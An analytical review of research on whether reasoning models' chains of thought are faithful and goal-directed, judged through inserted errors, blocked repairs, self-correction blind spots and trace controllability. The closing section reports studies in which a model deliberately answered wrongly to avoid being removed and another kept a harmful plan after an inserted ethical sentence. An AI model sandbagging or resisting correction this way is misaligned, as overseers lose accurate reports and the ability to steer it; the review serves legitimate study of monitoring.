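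By this standard, the models were faithful in 46% to 58% of runs on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and in 49% to 68% on questions about global facts. Scores were usually higher when the false step was worded as a change of mind. With shifted options on GPQA, QwQ-32B scored 40% after an ordinary false step and 69% after one worded as a revision. Xiong and colleagues suspect that models sometimes overlook an ordinary step and continue with the reasoning they had already chosen. But the measure treats every continuation without an explicit correction as following the false step, so a model that restored the order of the options without saying so would also count as unfaithful.

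### Crossing the answer with the text

The answer alone cannot show whether the written reasoning is unfaithful, because the model can reach 64 with or without writing a repair. The table combines the answer with whether the trace contains a written repair.

| | The text repairs the error | The text does not repair the error |
|---|---|---|
| The answer recovers | The repair may have produced the answer, in which case the trace mattered. It may also have been for show. | The false step did not determine the answer. The model either ignored it or corrected it internally, and the text does not record which. |
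| The answer does not recover | The repair was itself wrong, or the model wrote a good repair and did not use it. | The model followed the error. The trace influenced the answer, and there is no sign of persistence. |

Recovery without a visible repair is the best evidence of unfaithfulness in the table, but it is weaker than it looks. Jia and Mu sorted continuations by whether they silently bypassed the error, corrected it or followed it. When Gemma-2-9B-IT continued solutions to GSM8K problems, 94.5% of the continuations were silent bypasses and only 1.6% were self-corrections. They conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy problems. However, a continuation that carries on with "so 512 = 8N" also counts as a silent bypass, and the model could well be getting N = 64 from that line. In that case, it would have bypassed one false sentence but relied on the rest of what it wrote.

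Silent recoveries are also hard to tell apart from self-corrections. Jia and Mu had a language model classify the continuations that had not followed the error, and the share it labelled silent ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions. Two people working from written definitions were much more consistent, agreeing on 97.4% of a sample of 500. They also found that the model had labelled too many silent recoveries as self-corrections. So people can make the distinction consistently, but the percentage of self-corrections reported by an automatic judge depends heavily on its instructions.

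### Blocking the repair

An experimenter can find out whether a written repair does any work by interfering a second time. Take the runs in which the model received the false equation, repaired it and answered 64. Go back to the point just before the repair, remove it, and let the model continue without it. As a control, do the same with some other sentence. The effect of the repair is then

P(64 | repair kept) − P(64 | repair blocked).

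In a hypothetical test, 90% of continuations reach 64 with the repair in place, 20% when the experimenter blocks it, and 88% when the experimenter instead removes an unrelated sentence. Blocking the repair lowers the rate by 70 percentage points, while removing the unrelated sentence lowers it by two, so the model is clearly using the repair. If 88% still reached 64 with the repair blocked, either the repair had no effect on the answer or it was one of several ways the model could recover.

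The test needs to block the corrected equation, however the model introduces it, because blocking the word "Wait" would not be enough. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports inserting either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step in traces by an OLMo-3 model. The model changed a value about equally often after each, with a difference of −1.2 percentage points and a margin of error that included zero. Automatic judges still rated its text as showing more inclination to revise after "Wait,". The word seems to change the tone of what follows more than the numbers in it. The model also wrote some marker of revision within two sentences in 37.8% of cases where the trace contained no inserted error.

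A harder problem is that the model may write the repair again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a method for this. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and look for later sentences with a similar meaning. If the content comes back, they go to that point and remove it again. The number of removals it takes before the content stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then compare the outcomes of the runs from which the content has disappeared with those of the original runs. (They also prefer replacements that the model could have written itself, because foreign text can set off corrections of its own.)

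High resilience in a repair would be interesting in its own right, because a model that writes "it should be 9N − 12" again after five deletions is showing persistence. But it also makes the repair's effect on the answer harder to measure. If the repair comes back in 95 of 100 continuations, the model may already have been confused for some other reason in the other five, and their wrong answers would make the repair look more important than it was. Macar and colleagues used the method mainly to study decisions in fictional workplace scenarios, so it has not yet settled the question about arithmetic repairs.

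In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to the full design. They took steps in which a model checks its own work, changed numbers in the reasoning before the check by small random amounts, and asked for the answer right after the check. In one example, the model followed the check and returned to the correct answer. In another, it gave a wrong answer even though the check was correct.

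They score each step of a trace by combining two comparisons:

score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Necessity is how much altering the step lowers the probability of the model's original answer when the earlier reasoning is intact. Sufficiency is how much it lowers that probability when the earlier reasoning has also been altered, so that it helps the model less. For example, if altering a check lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier reasoning is intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when it is altered, the score is (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. The model hardly needed the check when the earlier reasoning was intact, but the check did much more to preserve the answer when that reasoning was altered.

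Many steps scored close to zero on MATH, a set of competition problems. About 35% of the steps in traces by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those in traces by Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative, including some in which the model checked its work. Removing the lowest-scoring half of a trace left accuracy largely unchanged, which supports that description. The researchers also found a direction in the model's activations that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. Pushing the activations along it could make a model use a check it had been ignoring and correct an earlier error.

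These results show that a correct repair in the text does not guarantee that the model uses it, so explicit recovery is weaker evidence of faithfulness than Xiong and colleagues assume. But the model wrote these checks before anyone had introduced an error. Models may well rely more on repairs, because a repair has to change the course of the reasoning, while a check of a correct result only confirms it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which researchers insert an error, wait for the model to repair it, permanently block the repair, and measure the answer.

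### Scores that follow ability

If a model answers nearly every question correctly both with and without a trace, its two answers will nearly always match. On ARC Easy, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested was right 96% of the time with a trace and 96% without one. Two answers to the same question can differ only if at least one is wrong, so these could have differed on at most 8% of questions, however the model produced them. Its AOC on that set could hardly have been high. On AQuA, where its accuracy was 43% with a trace and 28% without, the answers could have differed much more often.

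Weak models can agree with themselves for a less flattering reason. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of model sizes on three families of open models. They saw similar trends under some conditions, but noticed that small models often favoured one letter regardless of the question. A model that nearly always picks A will seem to ignore its trace. They therefore shuffled the options, measured how often the model picked the same letter anyway, and divided by the result:

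normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers that are the same with and without a trace) / (share of letters that are the same after a shuffle)

The correction sharply reduced the unfaithfulness scores of the weaker models. After it, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the scores, up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a score which tracks accuracy so closely can be a good measure of faithfulness.

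A defender of the tests could reply that Lanham and colleagues predicted this link, since a more capable model needs a trace less. This seems right, but it means the score measures whether a model needs its trace, which is different from whether the trace is faithful. A model that could find 64 without writing anything might still work through the equation when it does write, and the four lines would then accurately record a process it could have skipped.

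A model can also react to an edit without using the reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models complete worked solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted parts of them. Corrupting the final third lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 percentage points, but the model had mostly been copying the last line, which stated the answer. After Garcia deleted only that line, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by four points.

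Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters copied the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. The copying seems to be mainly a weakness of small models. Discarding everything after an inserted mistake avoids this problem, but early answering is more vulnerable to it. On AQuA, the model rarely gave its final answer before the last two sentences. This could be because it had not finished working or because the trace stated the answer there.

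Garcia recommends that every study also give the model the question alone. If the model does as well that way as with the full solution, its answer will stay the same when the solution is corrupted, for reasons unrelated to the solution. This control would be easy to add to most recovery tests.

### Consistency is not access to the process

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. Tests of this kind look only at a model's outputs, so they measure self-consistency, or whether the outputs agree with each other. A model's traces and answers might always agree while something else determines both, just as a person can tell a false story consistently. On this view, a claim about faithfulness would need evidence from inside the model.

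The objection is sound about the model's inner process, but the trace is also an input. The model reads it back as it writes each new token, so editing it changes one of the causes of the answer. An insertion test can therefore show directly that the text influences the answer, but not that the text describes the computation inside the model. Jia and Mu limit their claims in the same way.

Comparing the scores with human judgement doesn't settle the dispute either. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared various behavioural scores with the human labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of traces marked as faithful or unfaithful. When the model's answer was correct, the scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. When the answer was wrong, no score did detectably better than chance. Predicting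 the label only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696 over the whole collection, which matched or beat every purpose-built score.

A language model that only read the traces did better, at 0.782 overall. This may not mean that reading detects unfaithfulness better than intervening does, because the people who wrote the labels couldn't see inside the models either. They may have marked traces as unfaithful because the reasoning looked poor, which a language model reading the traces would also notice. For recovery, the relevant figures are those for correct answers, and they suggest that a behavioural score is modest evidence about whether any single trace is faithful.

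### Problems that a model cannot solve without writing

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the trace to a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated work. The scratchpad need not describe everything the model thinks, but if the work is too hard to do without it, the important steps should appear there.

METR tested this with clues that pointed to the answers of mathematics questions the models could not solve. Some clues were simple, and others took work to decipher. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without a reasoning trace, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. A model can meet this fairly relaxed standard by showing its working while giving a false account of where the information came from. When METR required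 models to admit that they had used a clue, they did not do so reliably, even when the clues were complex.

Researchers can also measure how much a model needs its trace. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, defines this need as the model's accuracy with a trace minus its accuracy when it has to answer immediately. Across 11 models, the need varied with both the model and the task. Most needed a trace to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A problem set that forces one model to write down its reasoning may therefore be useless for testing another.

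This suggests that recovery tests would be more informative on problems the model rarely solves without a trace. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) used three types of puzzle that a small Qwen3 model solved 15% to 18% of the time without a trace and at least 92% of the time with one. If an experimenter inserted an error near the start of a trace for one of these puzzles and the model still usually found the answer, it could not have been ignoring its writing altogether, because it usually fails without a trace. It must have recovered largely by using the text that came after the error. An error near the end would be less informative, since the model might already have completed most of the solution in the earlier steps.

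Testing on hard tasks would yield fewer recoveries to study, because models follow errors more often on them. Even within MMLU, Jia and Mu found that Gemma's rate of following errors ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. But the few recoveries on hard problems are more informative about how a model uses its trace than high recovery rates on easy problems.

### Scores for traces that have gone wrong

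Liu and colleagues wanted to tell different kinds of failure apart, so they trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model to fail in known ways. One copy received the answer in the question and wrote a justification for it. Another wrote in a code, and a third wrote about an unrelated puzzle while solving the real one internally. The researchers measured how the probability of each model's answer changed when they removed the trace (necessity), reworded it (paraphrasability) or replaced it with irrelevant reasoning (substantivity). Each score mostly detected the failure it was designed for, although some of the signals weakened or were slow to appear during training.

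Necessity is the score that bears on post-hoc reasoning. If p is the probability of the answer with the trace and q is its probability without one, then

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

A score near 1 means that the model needed its trace, and a score near 0 means that it did not. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the score is 0.91, which is suitably high. But with p = 0.99 and q = 0.90, it is still 0.83, although the model would give the same answer nine times out of ten without writing anything. Dhoot's measure, p − q, would give 0.09 in this second case. The formula exaggerates small differences when both probabilities are high, as they are on easy problems.

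The copy trained to reason post hoc is also an unusually clear case, because its question included the answer. A model that settles on an answer by itself may do so gradually, and may still use part of what it writes. Liu and colleagues accept that a trace can pass all three tests without being perfectly faithful.

Some researchers have tried to follow the influence of the trace inside the model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to an answer, one from the question through the trace and the other straight from the question. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, call the direct route causal bypass. To detect it, they overwrite the model's activations at the positions of the trace with activations from a run that had no trace, and measure how far the log-probability of a fixed answer falls. They do the same at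 random positions elsewhere in the text, and compute

influence = (drop from the trace − drop from elsewhere) / (drop from the trace + drop from elsewhere),

with negative results set to 0. Drops of 3 and 1 would give an influence of 0.5.

On two factual questions the influence was 0, and on one logic problem it was 0.56. This matches Lanham and colleagues' results, in which the trace mattered least on factual questions. But the experiment was very small, with eight prompts and a model of half a billion parameters. Before interference, the model gave the fixed answers a probability of less than one in 200,000. A change in the probability of such unlikely answers reveals little about how the model reaches the answers it actually gives. The method would be more useful on a larger model after an inserted error, where it could show whether a recovered answer came through the repair or directly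 from the question.

### Faithful without a goal, and the reverse

A trace can be faithful even when the behaviour is not goal-directed. Suppose a program prints every operation as it carries it out, and someone overwrites a value halfway through. The program continues from the new value, arrives at 61 instead of 64, and prints exactly how it got there. Its record is perfectly faithful, but it has no mechanism for returning to 64. A language model that follows an inserted error to its conclusion behaves in much the same way, doing well on Lanham and colleagues' test without showing any persistence.

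The reverse is also possible. A model might solve the puzzle internally, retain the answer 64 however often its trace is edited, and write any derivation that looks plausible. Its behaviour could be directed at the correct answer even though its trace didn't explain how it got there. But the recovery test would be poor evidence of that goal, because the edits never led the model away from the answer.

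A trace can also influence the answer without being faithful. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, treats influence and faithfulness as separate properties, each of which can be high when the other is low. In Garcia's small models, for example, the last line of the solution almost completely determined the answer, but the correct reasoning above it did not show how the models had chosen that answer.

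Explicit recovery is the only result that could count as evidence of both faithfulness and goal-directedness, provided that the written repair affects the answer. This would be the case if the model answers 61 when the experimenter cuts the trace off after the false step, 64 when it can write a repair, and 61 again when the experimenter blocks the repair. Those results would show that the error changed the answer and the written repair corrected it. Without those comparisons, a final answer of 64 is compatible with a faithful or an unfaithful trace, and with the model having a goal or not.

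## What else could explain recovery besides pursuit of a goal?

A model could return to the right answer by solving the problem again from the question, by following a trained habit of writing "Wait" and checking, or by being good at the task. It might also have so little control over its trace that a repair is not evidence about its aims. The evidence is strongest for a trained habit, although a habit can serve a goal.

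### Solving the problem again from the question

In most of these tests, the model can still see the question above the edited trace. After the false step 500 + N = 9N + 12, it could ignore the trace, reread the puzzle and work out the answer, 64, from scratch. Its success would then show only that it can solve the puzzle, which the experimenter already knew. The model-swap experiment fits this explanation, since QwQ-32B recovered almost as often from a much weaker model's traces as from its own.

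Eight of the nine models that von Recum and colleagues tested probably did not start over most of the time, judging by the length of their traces. A model that starts over after an edit halfway through should end up with about 50% more text than before. These eight wrote only about 16% more on average after a false step, with edits spread from the 10% point to the 90% point. However, starting over could add less text than expected, since a second attempt can be much shorter than a first one that wandered.

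Models can also fail to recover when the question is visible. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors in the replies of 14 open models that had no reasoning training. Even with the question visible, the models often failed to correct errors that they could correct in another setting.

A more direct test would be to change the question after editing the trace. Suppose the puzzle now says that the new number is 4 less than nine times the original. The trace still says "12 less than nine times N" in words, followed by the equation with the wrong sign. The answer then indicates which text the model used:

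- 63 suggests that it went back to the question, since 500 + N = 9N − 4 gives 504 = 8N.
- 64 suggests that it repaired the equation from the words in the trace.
- 61 suggests that it followed the error.

An answer of 63 could come from a model that abandoned the trace because of the error, or from one that never used the trace. The experimenter could distinguish these by repeating the test with the correct equation, 500 + N = 9N − 12. If the model answers 64 after the correct equation and 63 after the false one, the error made it return to the question. If it answers 63 both times, it was relying on the question in both cases.

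Deleting the question would be simpler but less informative, because the trace may still contain everything the model needs to solve the problem again. This may have happened when Phan and colleagues hid the question.

### A habit of writing "Wait"

Reasoning models write "Wait" so often that recovery might be a by-product of this habit. A recheck usually follows the word in the text they learned from, so after writing "Wait" they recheck and find the error.

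Tsui's experiments are the best evidence for this. He placed the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted text is "The answer is 3." The model let this stand in its own reply but corrected it in the user's message. He measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

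A blind spot of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from the error in its own reply. The average blind spot across three sets of problems, from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics, was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

The two conditions differ in where the error appears in the conversation as well as in whose error it is. A model whose reply already ends with "The answer is 3" can stop there, but it is expected to respond to a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that his design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation.

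Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot on average. The table gives average accuracy (%) across the three problem sets when the error is in the model's own reply.

| Model without reasoning | Error only | Error and "Wait" | Its reasoning counterpart, error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
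| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

The Qwen3 rows compare two modes of the same model, so the model had the knowledge it needed in both. The modes differed in whether the model began to check. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot on average, which would explain why adding "Wait" after a false step in their traces made almost no difference in von Recum and colleagues' experiments.

Tsui traces the habit to training data. He counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in the examples that developers use to train chat models, and the median example had none. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. When he trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. The improvement carried over to mathematical problems even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model had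 apparently learned to recheck its work in general.

The 64.5% applies to planted errors. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how many of their own errors they could have caught, but it suggests that many errors in ordinary use would remain even if models habitually checked their work.

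Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They multiply together matrices that describe how a small change in the model's internal state at one step alters its state at the next. The size of the product's largest eigenvalue, ρ, indicates whether a disturbance grows or fades. They state that a blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction when the relative size of its effect on the internal state, κ, satisfies

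κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

They explain the effect of "Wait" by setting ρ at 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, far below the 0.243 they report for the word. But under their own theorem, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot to remove, and they call the threshold vacuous when ρ is 1 or more. The data also look doubtful. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four text models, exactly Tsui's figure for 14 models, although the rates they list for the four average about 36%. Their paper therefore adds little support for any explanation of the blind spot.

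### Where the habit comes from, and how far it reaches

Models can also learn to correct themselves during pre-training, before any reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI tested 40 partly trained versions of the open model OLMo-2, which had only learned to predict text. It gave each version reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait," and had the model continue.

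The company used six sets of tasks, which gave 240 combinations of task and version. The models overcame at least one planted error in 231 of these combinations and at least one of their own earlier errors in 154. Accuracy rose with the amount of training.

The "at least one" standard is easy to meet, and the company counted every right answer as reflection, even when the text mentioned no error. In some of these cases, the model may have solved the problem from scratch. Still, the models had never received a reward for a right answer, so they must have learned some of this behaviour by imitating text, perhaps text written by people who correct themselves.

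Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach self-correction directly. They trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training traces contained one to four false steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers then tested the models on more planted errors and on errors made by matching models trained only on correct traces.

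The habit hardly extended beyond planted errors. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of its twin's. On multiplication, it flagged 78% of the twin's errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. In a quarter of the uncorrected cases, it repeated the same wrong step. Accuracy on whole multiplication problems rose by less than five percentage points, and on Sudoku two of the three models gained about ten.

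On multiplication, the program that generated the planted errors could reproduce at least 95% of the models' real errors exactly, so unrealistic planted errors are not an obvious explanation. Wu and colleagues think that a model goes wrong at particular points in particular problems, and that the training did not teach it to recognise errors there.

Tsui's training seems more successful partly because he measured the improvement on planted errors, which the models in this study also handled well. He also used traces from reasoning models, which contain a wider range of corrections than one fixed sentence.

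These results show that a model can announce a mistake without being able to repair it. They also make it risky to infer from inserted errors how a model handles the errors it makes itself. An experimenter could test whether recovery depends on the verbal habit by preventing the model from writing "Wait", "But" and similar words after an inserted error and checking whether it still recovers.

### Does a trained habit rule out a goal?

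The origin of a behaviour does not determine whether it serves a goal. Engineers design a torpedo to steer towards its target, and a person who checks every sum out of habit may still want the right total. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) summarises how psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour. Habits are automatic and fairly insensitive to the value of their outcome, whereas goal-directed behaviour depends on what the actions will bring about. One test is to make the outcome less valuable. For example, an experimenter lets a rat that has learned to press a lever for food eat its fill, then watches whether it keeps pressing.

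A similar test on a trace would compare two false steps, one that would change the answer and one in a side calculation that the model never uses again. A model with a fixed habit of correcting falsehoods should correct both equally often. If the model mostly corrects the step that would change the answer, its corrections depend on the outcome.

Equal rates would be harder to interpret. The model might have the goal of writing only true statements, or it might be too early in the problem to tell which steps will matter. OLMo-3 often wrote markers of revision where nobody had inserted an error, which is already some evidence of automatic behaviour.

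The dispute over habits is partly about what a goal is. On the feedback account, even an automatic check could be part of a goal-directed system, just as the torpedo's automatic rudder is. Someone who thinks a goal must be represented inside the system would want more evidence than corrections in the text can provide.

### Being able to recover

A strong model may recover more often than a weak one only because it is better at mathematics. Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as how fully a model uses the abilities it has to pursue the goal it is given:

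goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly, and 0 means that it does no better than random choice. Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

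Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. In the tower task, a model cannot see the heights of the blocks and has to request noisy measurements, so it needs several per block. The researchers first asked models only to estimate the height of one block and recorded their errors. They then simulated how high the towers would be if a model measured that well throughout the task. Other tasks tested planning and carrying out a plan.

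Most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took only one of each block. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high for goal-directedness on a task in which the environment sometimes changed their actions at random, although they did not complete it perfectly. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

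Applied to traces, this approach requires a separate measure of whether the model can fix the inserted error when someone else presents it. Tsui's experiment provides one. These are his results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the last column obtained by dividing the first by the second:

| Problems | Recovery in the model's own reply (%) | Correct when the user presents the error (%) | Share of ability used |
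|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 46.2 | 90.6 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics with genuine model errors | 48.9 | 49.1 | 1.00 |

Judged by recovery alone, the model did about equally well on both sets. Judged against its ability, it left half its skill unused on the trivial questions and almost none on the harder ones. (The division assumes that random performance is zero, which is reasonable when the answer is not multiple choice.)

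The comparison can underestimate a model's ability. R1-Distill-Llama-70B recovered slightly more often from errors in its own reply than from errors in the user's message on both sets of multi-step mathematics problems, though not on the trivial questions. Its recovery rate for errors in the user's message therefore cannot have reflected its full ability on those two sets. Everitt and colleagues would likewise treat a score above 1 as a sign that they had misjudged what a model could do.

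It is also debatable whether an unused ability means a weaker goal. A single "Wait" raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 4.5% to 79.3%. By this definition, the word made the model much more goal-directed, but it may only have started a check that the model would not otherwise have begun. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a model may also balance its assigned task against tendencies from training, such as keeping its output short. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses, so their scores do not cover the systems that most recovery tests now focus on.

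### Acting on a mistaken picture

A model can also fail because it has a mistaken picture of its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this by measuring both a model's behaviour and its internal state. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls one move at a time, with the whole grid in the prompt. They also trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations.

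The reconstructed maps were imprecise. The model and the goal appeared on average less than two squares from their true positions, but walls were often missing. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate internal maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, account for a substantial share of the failures.

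This figure probably overstates how many wrong moves a mistaken map explains. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves will fit a mistaken map by chance. Across all moves, the model's behaviour matched the real grid somewhat better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%). Changing the activations in a single layer did not change the model's moves, so the experiment does not show that the maps guide its behaviour.

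In one variation, the model had a habit that worked against the goal. Arghal and colleagues put a key in the grid but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. They suspect that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.

The same method could make failures to recover easier to interpret. After a false step, researchers could try to decode, line by line, which answer the model is heading for. If a run ends at 61, the decoded answers might show whether the model had stopped representing 64 as the answer or still did so internally while the text led elsewhere. If a run ends at 64, a temporary shift towards 61 in the decoded answers would suggest that the error had changed the model's internal computation before it recovered.

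### How much control do models have over their traces?

If a model pursues a goal deliberately, one might expect it to have some control over its reasoning. Researchers have tested this by telling models how to write their traces, for example in lowercase letters or without a certain word. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a collection of more than 13,000 such tasks. The company tested 13 reasoning models, which complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces.

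abhayesian, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, cites the paper's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its trace and 61.9% of the time in its output. In *ReasonIF* (2025), a separate set of tests, even the best open model complied in fewer than 25% of traces. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on traces of 10,000 characters.

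According to OpenAI, models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. They had a stated target and detected that they had missed it, but did not return to it. A model that recovers from false mathematical steps may therefore be unable to steer its trace towards every target a user names. Training may explain the difference, since reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards reaching the right answer but reduced one OLMo-3 model's control score by more than a factor of ten.

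But how well a model follows constraints on the form of its trace is weak evidence of how well it controls the content. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that many failures began with the first word. Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a probability of 99.89% as the opening of its trace, and instructions about style lowered this only to 99.40%. Opening with "Okay" already breaks an instruction to write in capitals. Intervening on the opening and also giving the model examples raised average compliance by 34 percentage points in one model and 41 in another.

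Models therefore have some ability to comply that they don't use. METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) provides further evidence, since a small amount of extra training raised average compliance on unfamiliar instructions from 2.9% to 8.8% across four models.

Leaving information out seems to be a separate skill from adding or restyling it. Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models and found that those better at adding markers or changing style tended to be slightly worse at avoiding certain words. With so few models this is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat "control of the trace" as a single ability.

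Repairing 500 + N = 9N + 12 requires another kind of control. The model has to choose the right equation, but it can do so in its usual style, starting with its usual words. A model that cannot write its reasoning in capitals may still have no difficulty deciding what to calculate next. A model that can hardly change the form of its trace on request is also less likely to be making its repairs for show to a reader, which helps the recovery test in one respect.

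A better control would be to tell the model not to comment on mistakes, then insert the false equation. If the comments stop and the model still answers 64, it can control whether it reports a repair, and the report is not necessary for recovery. If it still writes "Wait, that's wrong", the comment is probably automatic. Yee and colleagues ran roughly the opposite test when they warned models to look for mistakes, but they tested reasoning in an ordinary reply, where models follow instructions much more reliably than in a trace.

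## What happens when the edit concerns the goal instead of a step towards it?

Models often return to the task in their instructions after inserted text has pointed them towards a different one, even when the instructed task is to give a wrong or harmful answer. This is better evidence of persistence than correcting an arithmetic error, because a model that corrects a sum could be returning to the truth rather than to its goal. It is still weak evidence, since the instructions remain in the model's context throughout, and models sometimes ignore text that they would not have written themselves.

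### Ten or sixty-four

After the false step 500 + N = 9N + 12, a model with a habit of correcting false statements and a model whose behaviour centres on solving the puzzle both end at 64. The two look alike as long as the target is the correct answer.

Suppose the question asks for the sum of the digits of the original number, which is 6 + 4 = 10. After the model reaches N = 64, the experimenter inserts "The question asks for the number itself." The mathematics is correct up to this point, so there is no faulty step to repair. An answer of 10 would suggest that the model kept the goal stated in the question, while an answer of 64 would suggest that the inserted sentence replaced it.

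Neither answer is conclusive. A model that answers 64 may still be trying to do what the question asks but misunderstand what that is. A model that answers 10 may only have noticed that the inserted sentence is false, which is easy to check by rereading the question. "I would rather give the number itself" would be a better insertion because it makes no claim about the question. As with a false step, cutting some runs off right after the insertion would show whether the edit affected the model at all.

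Some of Yang and colleagues' traces misstate the question. These come close to testing an edit to the goal alone, but they also contain reasoning about the wrong problem, so the steps change along with the goal.

### Told to answer wrongly

In an informal 2025 study, researchers gave two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, targets that conflict with the truth. They began with edits unrelated to the goal. After warning the models that someone might alter their thoughts, they deleted or added words, deleted sentences, or reworded one sentence. The models reported fewer than half of even the large changes and identified a reworded sentence no more often than chance. When the researchers inserted the sentence "I'm a pirate!", DeepSeek-R1 reported tampering in 42.2% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 1.4%.

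The next test used marketing questions from MMLU, of which DeepSeek-R1 normally gets about 95% right. The researchers told the model to answer incorrectly because they would remove it if it performed too well. Its accuracy fell to 5.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was avoiding the right answers. The researchers then started its trace with a promise to be honest and always choose the correct answer, but this did not stop it from answering wrongly. In one trace, the model wrote a reminder right after the promise that the user wants a wrong answer.

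In the last test, the prompt gave the model a harmful goal by describing it as an evil assistant, and told it to call out any thoughts that someone had tampered with. The researchers let it plan a reply to a medical question, cut the trace about halfway through, and added a sentence about the need for accurate and ethical advice. Harmful replies fell only from 100% to 92%. DeepSeek-R1 reported tampering in 38% of edited traces, compared with 2% of unedited ones. In one trace, it rejected the added sentence as foreign and immediately returned to its harmful plan.

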